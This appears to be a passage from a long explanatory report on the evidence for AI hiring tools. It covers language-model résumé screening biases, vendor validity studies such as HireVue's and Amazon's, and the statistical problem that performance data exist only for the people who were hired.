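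They also asked the models for six kinds of answer: a yes-or-no decision, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two candidates and a ranking of four. Scores from 0 to 100 reflected changes in qualifications best, while yes-or-no decisions often stayed the same. MiniMax-M3's average score for one software engineer fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 when they added three preferred ones, but the model shortlisted all three versions every time. On the checklist, the models reliably detected added qualifications but were worse at detecting that a required one was missing, with rates from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

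Comparing résumés directly introduced an order bias. All four models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra picked it less than half the time when it came first. In rankings of four, the strongest candidate did best when listed last. Castleman and colleagues randomised the order of their pairs, so any order bias in their models would appear only as extra errors. An employer can remove most of this bias by running each comparison in both orders, which doubles the number of comparisons.

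Roy and colleagues found no systematic effect of caste-associated surnames, but changing the surname sometimes changed an individual résumé's score sharply. GPT-OSS-120B scored the same IT résumé 55 with one surname and 78 with another. The researchers picked out such cases afterwards because they were striking, and the gaps went in both directions, which suggests instability more than prejudice.

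The problem therefore persists in newer models, at least open-weight ones. Neither study included the proprietary models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released during 2026. Those models would probably make fewer mistakes on the Castleman test, since larger and newer models did better on it.

It is harder to say how much of this applies to specialist products. Some work in a similar way. Castleman and colleagues cite, among other examples, a Greenhouse feature that scores applicants against required and "nice-to-have" qualifications, and a LinkedIn assistant that uses OpenAI models. But a vendor may add its own prompts, rules and averaging, which could make the product perform better or worse than the underlying model.

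### The same qualifications in different words

Privacy International also had ChatGPT write a CV for each role from the job posting and a list of the person's previous jobs. Both platforms scored these CVs higher than the ones the staff had written, even though the AI-written CVs left out the names of employers and universities and contained unfilled placeholders, including one for the degree. On Talenteria, the best AI-written CV scored 3.67 points out of 10 higher than the worst human-written one, although comparing extremes exaggerates the typical gap.

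Talenteria said that it does not deliberately favour AI-written CVs, and that a CV tailored to a job description may score higher because it contains more matching terms. That is plausible, since similar wording raises match scores. But the comparison can't separate style from content, because the ChatGPT CVs also borrowed phrases from the posting and left out facts.

Other researchers have held the facts constant. For *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), which studied whether models favour AI-written résumés, they told a language model to polish the summary at the top of a résumé without adding, removing or exaggerating anything. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, went further in a study from September. They took 17 occupations from O*NET, the US database of what jobs require, and created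 six fictional candidates for each: two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified. They then wrote every candidate's résumé in five forms:

- a plain version with bullet points
- a wordier version that repeated the same facts
- a version in paragraphs
- a version polished in the manner of an AI writing tool
- a version with the scrambled layout that often results when software extracts text from a file

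An automatic check compared the facts in each version with the candidate's record and rejected five of the 510 résumés. Each model scored every résumé separately, so their order could not affect the result. The researchers then compared candidates for the same job two at a time. They calculated how often the stronger candidate scored higher, and how often the outcome changed when they replaced the plain résumés with another form.

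The best model, Llama 3.1 8B, put the stronger candidate first in 78% of pairs, but 30% of its comparisons changed with the presentation. Mistral 7B was right in 64% of pairs, and 41% of its comparisons changed. Across the models in the main results, between 29% and 46% of comparisons changed. The researchers broke the changes down by cause for one model, Qwen2.5 7B. Scrambled layout had the largest effect, at 47%, followed by AI polish, at 40%. An applicant can't easily see either problem. For example, the layout may look perfect on the screen while the extracted text is jumbled.

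These rates look worse than they would for a large employer, for two reasons. They count every change, even from a tie to a narrow preference, and one pair in five consisted of candidates at the same level, where a change does little harm. More importantly, the models had only about two to eight billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the small Llama model was also among the weakest in the Castleman test. The study is good evidence that a model can be fairly accurate and still be sensitive to presentation, but the size of the effect in current commercial products is unknown.

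### What a pass proves

A tool that fails badly on consistency can't predict job performance well, because its reliability sets a mathematical limit on how well it can predict. Tests with a known right answer also assume that the qualifications in the job posting help people do the job. If an employer asks for a degree that makes no difference to the work, a tool that correctly ignores the degree will fail the test. Roy and colleagues asked 15 experts in the relevant fields to check their job criteria and the intended order of the résumés. Average agreement was 81%, which is well above chance but means that some of the "right" answers are debatable.

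The pairs are also easier to compare than real applicants, because one candidate always has every qualification the other has. In real hiring, each applicant usually has some advantage over the other. For example, one might know the database software and have three years of experience, while the other has eight years but has never used the software. Nobody can tell from the résumés alone which of them would do better, so this kind of test can't include such pairs. Castleman and colleagues therefore describe their conditions as necessary but not sufficient.

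Chen and Xiao's study includes a tool that passes every test. To check their method, they wrote a program that looked for the listed skills and tasks in a résumé and added them to the years of experience to get a total. It put the stronger candidate first in every pair, and its decisions never changed with the presentation. They point out that both results follow from how they built the test. The program has no information about whether people with more of those skills and years do better work. If they don't, its correlation with job performance is zero, but it would still get perfect marks.

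## How well do scores predict performance among people who were hired?

An employer can compare a tool's scores with the job performance of the people it hires. A few companies have published such comparisons, and most of the correlations are between 0.1 and 0.3. For many of the tools on sale, nobody has published one.

### What vendors disclose

The best count of what vendors publish is several years old. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* covers 18 vendors, selected from 322 recruitment companies because they sold algorithmic assessments and described them in enough detail on an English-language website. In April 2019, the researchers followed every internal link on each site, downloaded the reports and watched the webinars, looking for, among other things, any information about validation, which means checking that an assessment measures or predicts what it should.

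Thirteen of the 18 vendors of AI hiring tools gave no information about validation. ActiView and Plum.io claimed to have validated their products but gave no details. Koru partly described its validation, and pymetrics had a small case study. Good&Co had several fairly rigorous studies, but they covered its psychological test and not the algorithm that recommended candidates for "culture fit". By contrast, 15 of the 18 mentioned bias.

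These numbers describe only what vendors published on their websites. The researchers did not request product demonstrations, so a vendor that showed its validity studies only to customers would count as having disclosed nothing. They also accepted any information about validation, not only correlations with job performance, so at most three of the 18 vendors could have had a validity coefficient on their websites.

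Nobody seems to have repeated the count. ERE's *What Happens to AI Hiring When the Uniform Guidelines Disappear*, an article in the recruitment trade press, criticizes vendors for often calling their tools "predictive" without publishing validity evidence for particular roles or data on performance over time. This criticism is a general observation, not a survey finding.

HireVue, which sells video interview software, was one of the thirteen. Its staff have since published what is probably the most detailed validity study of a commercial AI interview tool.

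### Recorded interviews

In *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* (2024), Liff, Mondragon and colleagues described how they built and tested the software. Four of the five authors worked at HireVue and the fifth at Utah State University.

The tool scores 15 competencies, such as problem solving, dependability and communication. To build it, HireVue trained 30 people to mark real applicants' recorded answers on a five-point scale, with at least two people marking each answer. Software transcribed the answers, and the researchers fitted a regression model that predicts the average mark from the words, without using tone of voice or facial expression. The model's scores correlated 0.66 with the human marks on answers it had not been trained on.

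The model was trained on interview ratings and never on performance data, so the later comparison with performance at five American employers was a fair test.

| Job | Measure of performance | Design | People | Uncorrected r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance sales, call centre | Revenue relative to marketing spend | Predictive | 228 | 0.27 |
| Customer service, sporting goods call centre | Mix of supervisors' evaluations, adherence to standards and customer surveys | Predictive | 165 | 0.23 |
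| Customer service, insurance call centre | Customer satisfaction survey | Concurrent | 259 | 0.26 |
| Maintenance, large manufacturer | Supervisor's rating after three months, on a three-point scale | Predictive | 292 | 0.20 |
| Customer service, another insurance call centre | Supervisor's rating after three months, on a three-point scale | Predictive | 180 | 0.23 |

The average correlation, weighted by sample size, is 0.24. Liff and colleagues did not correct it because they knew too little about how the employers had combined the scores with other selection methods. Allowing only for chance, the plausible range with 1,124 people is about 0.18 to 0.29, so the correlation is very unlikely to be zero. The five results differ no more than they would by chance, so they are no evidence that the tool works better for sales staff than for maintenance workers.

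The study's performance measures are a strength. Campion describes the study as predicting supervisors' ratings, but only two of the five employers relied on those alone. The other three used measures such as revenue, which is much less open to prejudices that supervisors may share with the people who marked the interviews.

The study's narrow range of jobs is a weakness. Four of the five employers ran call centres, where the work is mostly talking, so a recorded interview comes close to a sample of the job. The maintenance workers are the only group whose job isn't mainly conversation. The scores may also reflect general fluency more than separate skills. The tool's communication score correlated 0.74 on average with its scores for other competencies, but only 0.66 with the human marks for communication. Fluency is useful in a call centre, but an employer hiring accountants or nurses can't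 assume the scores would correlate equally well with performance.

Liff and colleagues also don't explain how they chose the five employers. Elsewhere in the study they used data from 34 organisations that had already used the tool for hiring, so the five may be the ones that kept good records or where the tool did well.

Inconsistent scoring can explain little of why the correlation is 0.24 rather than 1. When applicants took two interviews covering the same competency, about six weeks apart on average, their scores correlated 0.72. By the ceiling formula, a tool that reliable could in principle reach an r of 0.85.

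Nobody scored the same interviews by hand at the five employers, so the study can't show whether a trained person would have predicted performance better. The researchers compared their 0.24 with an uncorrected average of 0.32 for structured interviews scored by people, and called it lower but in a comparable range. They argued that the time saved makes up for the difference. If a person needs half an hour to score an interview, an employer with 25,000 applicants a year would save 12,500 hours.

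### Work simulations

Amazon ran the comparison that HireVue's study lacks. In *Developing and Validating Automated Scoring for an Audio Constructed Response Simulation*, Liu, McNeney and five colleagues, all of whom worked at Amazon, tested a simulation in which people listen to five workplace scenarios and record what they would say to their coworkers.

For this concurrent study, the researchers invited 9,940 interns and recent graduates whom the company had hired into professional jobs, such as software engineering and product management, and 3,174 took part. Forty psychologists rated the recordings on six interpersonal skills and decision-making. The researchers then trained BERT, an older type of language model, to predict the average rating from a transcript, and held out 30% of the recordings for testing.

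Managers separately rated the participants' job performance, and the researchers dropped ratings that managers had little confidence in. This left 290 people with both a score and a rating.

| Score | r with overall performance | r with performance in the skills tested |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts, average of seven skills | 0.13 (0.25 corrected) | 0.14 (0.20 corrected) |
| Software, average of seven skills | 0.12 (0.23 corrected) | 0.15 (0.21 corrected) |
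| Software, weakest to strongest skill | 0.08 to 0.17 (0.19 to 0.25 corrected) | 0.11 to 0.21 (0.17 to 0.25 corrected) |

The software predicted performance weakly, about as well as the experts it imitated. With 290 people, an r of 0.12 is compatible with a true correlation between almost zero and about 0.23.

The corrected figures for overall performance are nearly twice the uncorrected ones. The researchers adjusted for range restriction because Amazon had already screened these employees with other tests and structured interviews. They also adjusted for unreliable performance ratings, using the old rule of thumb that their reliability is 0.52. With the newer estimate of 0.65, the corrected 0.23 would be about 0.21.

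The choice between the two figures matters to an employer. Suppose again that half of all applicants would do well and the employer hires the top tenth by score. An r of 0.12 would give about 58 good hires in 100, and an r of 0.23 would give about 66. Hiring at random would give about 50.

The researchers also tested whether the simulation improved predictions beyond Amazon's existing assessments. For the job with the most participants (135), the existing assessments accounted for 2.4% of the variation in managers' ratings, and adding the simulation raised this to 5.2%. The sample is so small that the gain could be chance (p = 0.05), but whether a new tool improves predictions is the right question for an employer that already has a selection process.

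The researchers found no sign that the scores predicted performance differently for different ethnic groups, but they calculated that they had only a 14% to 41% chance of detecting a small difference.

*Improving measurement and prediction in personnel selection* (Koenig, Tonidandel and colleagues, 2023) includes the Amazon study as one of its six, so that study should not be counted twice. Sixteen of the paper's 24 authors worked for companies, including Amazon and two sellers of hiring assessments, Modern Hire and Development Dimensions International.

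Two of the six studies don't concern job performance. In one, researchers tested whether software trained on answers to some questions could match experts' marks on answers to a new question, using 7,017 responses from applicants to more than 50 organisations. This matters to employers because they often replace questions to prevent cheating, but the results can't show whether the marks predict job performance. In the other, researchers used software to extract the skills a job requires from its description.

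The remaining three add to the evidence on performance:

- Software scored written answers in assessment centres, where candidates work through simulated business problems, at least as reliably and validly as human assessors.
- Adding software-scored open questions to an employer's existing tests slightly improved the prediction of performance.
- One algorithm predicted both productivity and turnover, in the study of warehouse workers already mentioned.

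According to Campion's summary, performance in the first two was measured by supervisors' ratings, as in the Amazon study, and the employees were managers and technical professionals.

*Use of artificial intelligence in leadership competency development and selection*, published in the *Consulting Psychology Journal* in March 2026, is a study of simulations for leaders. Pieter Bronkhorst and Jurgen Becker built its model from the written answers of 15,411 people who had applied for leadership jobs at 283 companies between 2012 and 2021. Bronkhorst works at Evalex Talent Solutions, an assessment firm, and at the University of the Western Cape.

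Earlier researchers had mostly chosen which skills the software would look for. Bronkhorst and Becker first used an algorithm to find groups of words that tended to occur together in the answers, which produced 38 themes. Psychologists then interpreted the themes as competencies, such as "strategic thinking", and labelled examples to train the model to recognise them (Dolan, 2026, *Can an algorithm judge a future leader?*). Among 1,168 new applicants, the model's overall scores correlated 0.63 with those of three experienced assessors.

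The researchers also assessed 80 leaders at an international manufacturer and looked at how their careers had progressed. Career progress is a more interesting outcome than agreement with assessors, but it is a poor measure of performance. Promotions depend partly on vacancies and on whether superiors like someone, and the qualities that impress an assessor may also impress a superior. Eighty people are also too few for a precise estimate. If the correlation were 0.24, the plausible range would be about 0.02 to 0.44.

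### Large language models

The tools in these studies use older techniques and were trained on thousands of answers that people had scored. Many newer products use a large language model with written instructions and little or no training for the task. No published study seems to have compared such a model's scores for job applicants with their later job performance.

Researchers have mostly compared AI scores with human judgments rather than with job performance. *Towards Smarter Hiring* (2025) compared several language models' scores for transcripts of spoken interviews with the average marks of three human evaluators. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo came close to the human marks on qualities such as fluency, politeness, relevance and grammar. The résumé studies described earlier didn't use job performance either. Castleman and colleagues used constructed pairs, and Eightfold's researchers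 used employers' past decisions.

The closest attempt to use real performance comes from competency modelling, which identifies what distinguishes strong employees from weak ones in a particular job. *Exploring a New Competency Modeling Process with Large Language Models* (2026) proposes setting aside some interview transcripts, having a language model score them on the chosen competencies, and comparing the scores with the interviewees' actual performance. The purpose is to choose the best description of the job. The interviewees already have performance records, so this doesn't test a hiring tool on applicants.

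Many employers still have the applications and recorded interviews of people they hired years ago, and they know how those people performed. They could score the old material with a current model in an afternoon and correlate the scores with job performance, without waiting for data on new hires. Vendors could do the same with their customers' data. The time a validity study takes is therefore unlikely to explain the lack of published results.

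Newer models may well predict better than the older software. Liff and colleagues expected their results to become a lower limit as language technology improved. But a better model gains little if it is still trained to reproduce interviewers' marks. In the Amazon study, software that copied the experts perfectly would have reached 0.13 instead of 0.12. Larger gains would have to come from information that the experts missed, and only performance data can show whether a model has found any.

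### Personality

*Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* (Hickman, Bosch and colleagues, 2021), funded by the US National Science Foundation, is one of the most careful tests of personality inference. It used 1,073 mock interviews with students and online workers, in three groups that each answered different questions. The models used words, voice and facial expression. Some were trained to predict how people described their own personality on a questionnaire, and others to predict how trained observers described it after watching the video.

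The models trained on observers' descriptions did fairly well, though their reliability was mixed. They still agreed with observers when the researchers applied them to a group that had answered different questions, and they predicted academic results. Liff and colleagues noted that scores from interviews about two weeks apart correlated 0.50 on average. Hickman and colleagues found little evidence of reliability or validity for the models trained on people's own descriptions.

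Academic results are a real outcome, but they aren't job performance, and a mock interview lacks the pressure of a real one. The earlier studies that Hickman and colleagues reviewed also used observers' descriptions as the standard, in one case for 10,000 fifteen-second clips from YouTube. Campion found none that had shown a link with job performance. Personality questionnaires have been weak predictors, partly because applicants can fake their answers. Software that judges behaviour might avoid that problem, but nobody has shown that it does.

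### Tools shown not to work and tools not shown to work

Critics who say a hiring tool isn't valid may mean that researchers tested it and found no relationship with performance, or only that nobody has published a test. In the second case, the tool may still work. The published evidence differs by type of tool.

| Type of tool | Evidence on job performance | What this supports |
|---|---|---|
| Software that scores recorded interview answers | r of 0.20 to 0.27 at five employers | Modest prediction, mainly in call centres |
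| Software that scores answers in work simulations | r of about 0.12 at Amazon, and favourable results in three other studies | Weak to modest prediction in a few jobs |
| Models that score application forms for one occupation | A study of schoolteachers that Campion cites, covering performance and turnover | Prediction shown in at least one occupation |
| Résumé match scores | None found | Not shown to work |
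| Large language models that rank résumés or score interviews | None found | Not shown to work |
| Games | A small case study on a vendor's website in 2019 | Not shown to work in public evidence |
| Personality inferred from interviews | None; some models predict academic results | Not shown to work |
| Facial expression and voice, added to words | Little improvement in prediction, according to Campion | Close to shown not to help |

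The evidence comes close to showing failure only for the last row, and Campion says few reputable vendors still sell such analysis, partly because of the public reaction. Models trained on people's own descriptions of their personality are also doubtful, because they don't seem to measure personality well. The gap in the evidence matters more in practice for résumé tools, since employers use them on the most applicants.

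### The favourable reading and its limits

Campion concludes from the same literature that there is enough evidence to support using machine learning in hiring. Nearly 20 studies have appeared in leading journals since 2016, and Campion relies mainly on the findings that software agrees with human raters as closely as they agree with each other and that it predicts performance about as well as established tests.

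The first finding is solid. Amazon's study is an especially clear example because its experts agreed poorly with one another, with a single-rater reliability of only 0.21 to 0.29. One expert's marks would therefore correlate only about 0.42 with the average of five colleagues' marks, while the software's scores correlated 0.66 to 0.74 with such averages. However, Liu and colleagues overstate the reliability of those averages. They report a figure above 0.9, which matches the formula for an average of all 40 experts, but no more than six experts marked any one person. For five or six raters, the reliability is nearer 0.65 to 0.70.

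How useful it is for software to agree with human raters depends on the raters. Replacing Amazon's experts with software saves money, but the experts' own marks predicted performance only weakly, even though they were trained psychologists who followed detailed marking guides.

Whether AI tools predict performance as well as older hiring methods depends on which tool and method are compared. HireVue's uncorrected 0.24 matches Campion's uncorrected figure for mental ability tests, while Amazon's 0.12 is lower. Amazon's corrected 0.23 is also well below the corrected figure for those tests, though psychologists now dispute how large such corrections should be. Campion writes that machine learning predicts performance as well as or better than existing procedures, but HireVue's researchers rank their tool below structured interviews scored by people.

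Most of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the result. Employees of vendors or large employers wrote most of the studies described above, and Campion co-wrote the 2016 study that opened this line of research. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, since companies hold data that outsiders can't get, independent reviewers examined the studies in Koenig and colleagues' collection, and Amazon published a correlation that its researchers called lower than desired. But vendors have little reason to publish a study that finds no correlation, so the average published correlation is probably higher than what the average tool on the market achieves.

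The evidence may also be out of date. HireVue's researchers presented parts of their work at a conference in 2022, and Evalex's training text ends in 2021, before most applicants had a chatbot to write their answers. If weak and strong candidates now submit equally polished answers, a score based on words will separate them less well. Campion lists this concern among the open questions, along with how valid software is for matching candidates to jobs and whether general language models score candidates as well as purpose-built tools do.

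The most basic limit of these studies is that every correlation comes from people who were hired. Liff and colleagues list the gender of 20,960 applicants at the four employers where they scored people before hiring, and have performance data for 865 of them, or about 4%. At the insurance call centre in the last row of their results, they have ratings for 180 of more than 12,000 applicants.

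## Why do the people hired say so little about the people rejected?

Employers hire the applicants who look most promising to a recruiter, a tool or both, so the people they hire differ systematically from the people they reject. If employers hired by lottery, performance data on 4% of applicants would be plenty, since pollsters describe whole countries by sampling a far smaller share of the population. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the general problem that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision process the system is meant to improve.

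### What an employer can and cannot compute

Let X be everything the employer has recorded about an applicant, including the score. Let D be the decision, with D = 1 if the employer hires the applicant and D = 0 if it rejects them. Let Y be how the applicant would perform if hired, simplified to 1 for doing well and 0 for not. The employer knows X and D for every applicant, but it sees Y only when D = 1.

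*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues, gave this kind of data its name. Earlier human decisions caused the gaps in the data, and the people who made those decisions may have relied on things that were never recorded, such as how an applicant came across in person. This unrecorded information makes the problem much harder.

| What the employer might want to know | Can it compute this from its records? |
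|---|---|
| Share of the people it hired who do well, P(Y = 1 given D = 1) | Yes |
| Correlation between score and performance among the hired | Yes |
| Share of each kind of applicant that it hires | Yes |
| Share of rejected applicants who would have done well | No |
| Share of all applicants who would do well | No |
| False rejection rate, P(D = 0 given Y = 1) | No |
| Correlation between score and performance among all applicants | No |
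| Success rate of the people a different tool would choose | Only for those it also hired |

A tool's published accuracy usually covers only the people who were hired. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) similarly points out that benchmarks measure a model's error only for people selected by earlier decisions.

Treating the people hired as if they were all the applicants can give absurd results. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) examines a common fairness measure that compares two groups by the share of their good candidates who are accepted. If an analyst uses data only on accepted people, that share is 100% for both groups, so the measure shows no disparity however the employer treated them. The same data would also give every hiring tool a false rejection rate of zero.

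A large employer may have performance data on very few of its applicants. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) studies a Fortune 500 firm's hiring for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Of the 48,719 people who applied in 2016 and 2017, the firm rejected 95% on their résumés and interviewed 2,617. The researchers had performance ratings for 296 people, or 0.6% of applicants. The ratings had only three levels: below average, average and above average.

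### Hiring strictly by score

The simplest case is selection by a score alone, because no unrecorded information affects the choice. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* (2016) gives the example of medical schools in Austria, which choose students only by an entrance examination.

Suppose the correlation between score and performance is 0.50 among all applicants, both are normally distributed, and the employer hires the top 20% by score. The people it hires all have high scores, so their scores differ less than those of applicants in general. Let k be the standard deviation of scores among the hired divided by the standard deviation among all applicants. For the top 20% of a normal distribution, k is about 0.47. The correlation among the hired is then

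r(hired) = r × k / √(1 − r² + r² × k²)

With these numbers, it is 0.50 × 0.47 / √(0.75 + 0.25 × 0.22), or about 0.26.

The formula divides the variation in performance into a part that the score predicts and a remainder. Among all applicants, the predicted part is r², or 25%, and the remainder is 75%. Hiring only high scorers shrinks the predicted part to 25 × 0.22, or about 5.5 points, and leaves the remainder at 75. Among those hired, the score therefore accounts for 5.5 of 80.5 points, or about 7%, and the correlation is the square root of that, 0.26.

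The people the tool chose perform on average 0.70 standard deviations better than the average applicant. The employer can't see this gain because it has no average applicants to compare them with.

| Share of applicants hired, by score alone | r among the hired if r is 0.50 among all applicants | r among the hired if r is 0.24 among all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Top half | 0.33 | 0.15 |
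| Top fifth | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Top tenth | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Top 1% | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The most selective employers gain the most from a good tool but also see the weakest evidence that it works. If a tool's scores have a correlation of 0.11 with performance among employees, the correlation among all applicants could be 0.24 if the employer followed the tool strictly, or 0.11 if it ignored the tool. The employer can use correction formulas to distinguish these cases because it has the scores of everyone who applied.

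Psychologists have long known that it is a mistake to judge an exam used for selection by how well it ranks the people it selected. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, quote the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called this mistake a "time-honoured fallacy" more than half a century earlier. Zimmermann and colleagues say that many studies still report uncorrected correlations, perhaps because raising them by formula feels like cheating.

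Few employers rely on one score alone. *Construct-level predictive validity of educational attainment and intellectual aptitude tests* (2013), an analysis of the selection of British medical students, notes that most selection also depends on other information. Zimmermann and colleagues simulated the effect by generating 1,000 applicants with a test score and school grades that were unrelated to each other, then admitting the 20% with the highest total. The correlation between the test and later success was 0.57 among all applicants and 0.37 among those admitted.

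Part of that loss comes from the narrower spread of scores. The rest arises because applicants with poor test scores got in only if their grades were excellent, which hid some of the test's ability to predict. Test scores and grades were unrelated among applicants, but their correlation among those admitted was −0.71.

### Hiring on unrecorded information

The analyst in that simulation had the grades and could adjust for them, but an analyst can't adjust for something a recruiter noticed and never wrote down.

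Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants, half with high scores and half with low scores. Of the 500 high scorers, 300 would succeed in the job, compared with 150 of the 500 low scorers. Recruiters hire 100 high scorers at random, and 60 of them succeed. They also meet the low scorers and hire 50 who impress them. These recruiters are good judges, so 30 of the 50 succeed.

| | Applicants | Would succeed | Hired | Succeeded after hiring | Success rate among the hired |
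|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 500 | 300 (60%) | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Low score | 500 | 150 (30%) | 50 | 30 | 60% |

Among all applicants, high scorers are twice as likely as low scorers to succeed, and the correlation between having a high score and succeeding is 0.30. The correlation is zero among those hired, so an employer looking only at its own staff would conclude that the score is useless.

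Acting on that conclusion would lead the employer to make worse hires. It has rejected 400 high scorers, of whom 240 (60%) would succeed, and 450 low scorers, of whom 120 (27%) would. If it fills 50 more places at random from the rejected high scorers, it can expect 30 good hires, compared with about 13 from the rejected low scorers.

Li and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they evaluated the firm's recruiters. They built a model of which applicants the recruiters tended to interview, and used its predictions as the recruiters' implicit score for each applicant. Among the people interviewed, this score had only a very weak, negative correlation with being hired. The researchers pointed out that the recruiters could still be good at their work if they had screened out the worst applicants before the interviews.

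Unrecorded information was probably a small problem at this firm. The recruiters never met the applicants, and the firm's software reduced each application to a fixed set of fields, so recruiters generally didn't see cover letters or résumé layouts. They did see some things the models lacked, such as the name of an applicant's university, where the models had only its rank. A comparison of strict and lenient recruiters showed no sign that the strict ones chose better people. Unrecorded information matters much more after an interview, because the interviewer has spent an hour with the candidate and may have recorded only a score out of five.

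The bias can also make a score look better than it is. Suppose the recruiters had instead hand-picked the 100 high scorers, of whom 90 succeeded, and chosen the 50 low scorers at random, of whom 15 succeeded. The success rates among the hired would be 90% and 30%, and the correlation would be 0.62, about twice the true figure. Favouritism could have a similar effect, because low scorers hired mainly for knowing a manager may do worse than low scorers in general.

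A tool trained on such data repeats the error. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that would select 50 theatre majors for interviews when recruiters have interviewed only five. If those five were better than the other 45 in ways the data don't show, the model will overestimate theatre majors and recommend too many of them.

### Why more data of the same kind does not help

With more data, an employer can estimate the correlation among its hires more precisely, but it needs the correlation among applicants. In the example of hiring strictly by score, an employer with 100 hires would have a plausible range of about 0.07 to 0.43, which excludes both zero and the true correlation of 0.50 among applicants. With 10,000 hires, the range would shrink to about 0.24 to 0.28.

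In the example of the hand-picked low scorers, an employer that makes no assumptions can conclude little from its records. It knows that 60 of the 500 high scorers succeeded and 40 did not, but not how the other 400 would have done. The share of high scorers who would succeed could therefore be anything from 12% to 92%. For low scorers, it could be anything from 6% to 96%. The success rate of high scorers could be as much as 86 percentage points above that of low scorers, or as much as 84 points below it.

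These limits narrow only if the employer hires a larger share of each group, so having ten times as many applicants and hires would leave them unchanged. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) analyzes this situation formally and derives only "partial identification" results when the decision maker may have seen more than the record contains. Even unlimited data would then leave a range of possible answers. Getting a single answer requires assuming that the decisions depended on nothing relevant outside the record and that every kind of applicant had some chance of acceptance, a condition called overlap.

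Successes are more common among the hired than among applicants. Developers can offset this imbalance by giving failed hires more weight in training, but that provides no outcomes for rejected candidates. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) describes a common belief that the imbalance is the main difficulty. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argued in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard adjustments for a biased sample often fail even when the decision makers had no unrecorded information. For example, if recruiters reject everyone with a five-year career gap, there are no outcomes for such people to give more weight to.

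Other developers fill the gaps with guesses. According to Li and colleagues, a common approach is to label every applicant the employer didn't interview as a failure. The resulting success rate is really the product of two numbers:

P(hired and succeeds) = P(hired) × P(succeeds, if hired)

In the example, high scorers would get a rate of 20% × 60%, or 12%, and low scorers 10% × 60%, or 6%. This ranks the groups correctly, but only because the recruiters hired more high scorers. If they had instead hired 50 high scorers at random and hand-picked 100 low scorers from the same applicants, and 60% of each group of hires had succeeded, the rates would be 6% and 12%. The tool would then learn to prefer the weaker group.

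### Retraining a tool on its own hires

Vendors and employers often retrain a tool as new performance data arrive. If the tool influences who gets hired, it also influences the data it is later trained on. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops*, call this an ML model feedback loop. The loop arises because a candidate's record enters the new training data only if the candidate was hired.

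Retraining a hiring tool corrects some of its errors but not others. Suppose a tool estimates a success rate for each kind of applicant and recommends any kind with an estimate of at least 40%. Career changers would succeed 60% of the time, but through bad luck only three of the first ten hired do. The tool's estimate is 30%, so it stops recommending them. The employer then hires no more of them, so the estimate stays at 30% however often the vendor retrains the tool.

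If the tool instead overestimates a kind of applicant, the employer hires more of them, many do badly, and the estimate falls. Over time, the tool's remaining errors will therefore tend to be underestimates. When the true success rate is 60%, chance alone will produce three or fewer successes in ten hires about 5% of the time, so among 100 such kinds of applicant the tool would wrongly shut out about five.

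A tool can avoid this by deliberately choosing some people it is unsure about. Li and colleagues compared two models on the firm's data from 2018 and 2019. A standard model chose the applicants it predicted were most likely to get the job if interviewed. An exploring model added a bonus for applicants unlike those in its training data, so it favoured people who might turn out to be very good. After every 100 applicants, the researchers added the outcomes of those each model had chosen to its training data and retrained it. They could do this only for applicants the firm had interviewed.

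Neither model showed signs of learning over the 16 months, which the researchers attributed to the short period and the limited outcomes. They therefore simulated changes in the quality of one group at a time. In one simulation, Black applicants improved steadily during 2018 until all of them would have got the job if interviewed, while other groups stayed the same. The researchers then checked whom each model would choose from a fixed set of later applicants.

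The exploring model quickly chose more Black applicants, at first because of the bonus and then because it had seen them succeed. The standard model learned the same thing, but much more slowly. The exploring model's advantage was largest when the models had rarely chosen the improving group at the start. The simulated change is far more extreme than any an employer is likely to see, and the outcome was getting hired, not job performance. But the simulation does isolate the mechanism, since the standard model was slow only because it had too few examples.

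Rejection can also change who applies. Pagan and colleagues give an example from college admissions, in which members of a group with low admission rates may become discouraged and stop applying, until the group disappears from the pool. An employer in that position would lose even the data on X.

### Bad hires are visible and false rejections are not

An employer learns whether hiring someone is the right decision, and so whether rejecting them would be wrong, only if it hires them. Computer scientists call this one-sided feedback or "apple tasting", since the only way to learn whether an apple is good is to bite it. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2022) notes that a system with such feedback may be unable to observe even its total error.

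The employer that hand-picked low scorers made 150 hires, of whom 60 did badly. It knows who those 60 are, and it can retrain them, dismiss them or review why it chose them. It also rejected 360 people who would have succeeded, but it can't identify any of them. With 450 such applicants and only 150 places, 300 of those rejections were unavoidable. The other 60 happened because each bad hire took a place that one of these applicants could have filled.

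Employers probably lean towards caution because a recruiter who lets through a bad candidate may hear about it for months, while no one except perhaps the candidate will complain about a good one being turned away. When the number of places is flexible, raising the cut-off reduces the number of visible bad hires but leads to more rejections of good candidates, which managers don't see.

One-sided feedback can also make people overconfident. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in a review of research on judgment, used rejected job applicants to illustrate outcomes that nobody can observe. Their earlier mathematical model showed that people can learn to trust poor judgment, and keep trusting it, under a wide range of conditions. If 90% of applicants could do a job well, an employer whose interviews or hiring tool work no better than chance will still see about nine out of ten hires succeed, and may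 well credit the interviews or the tool.

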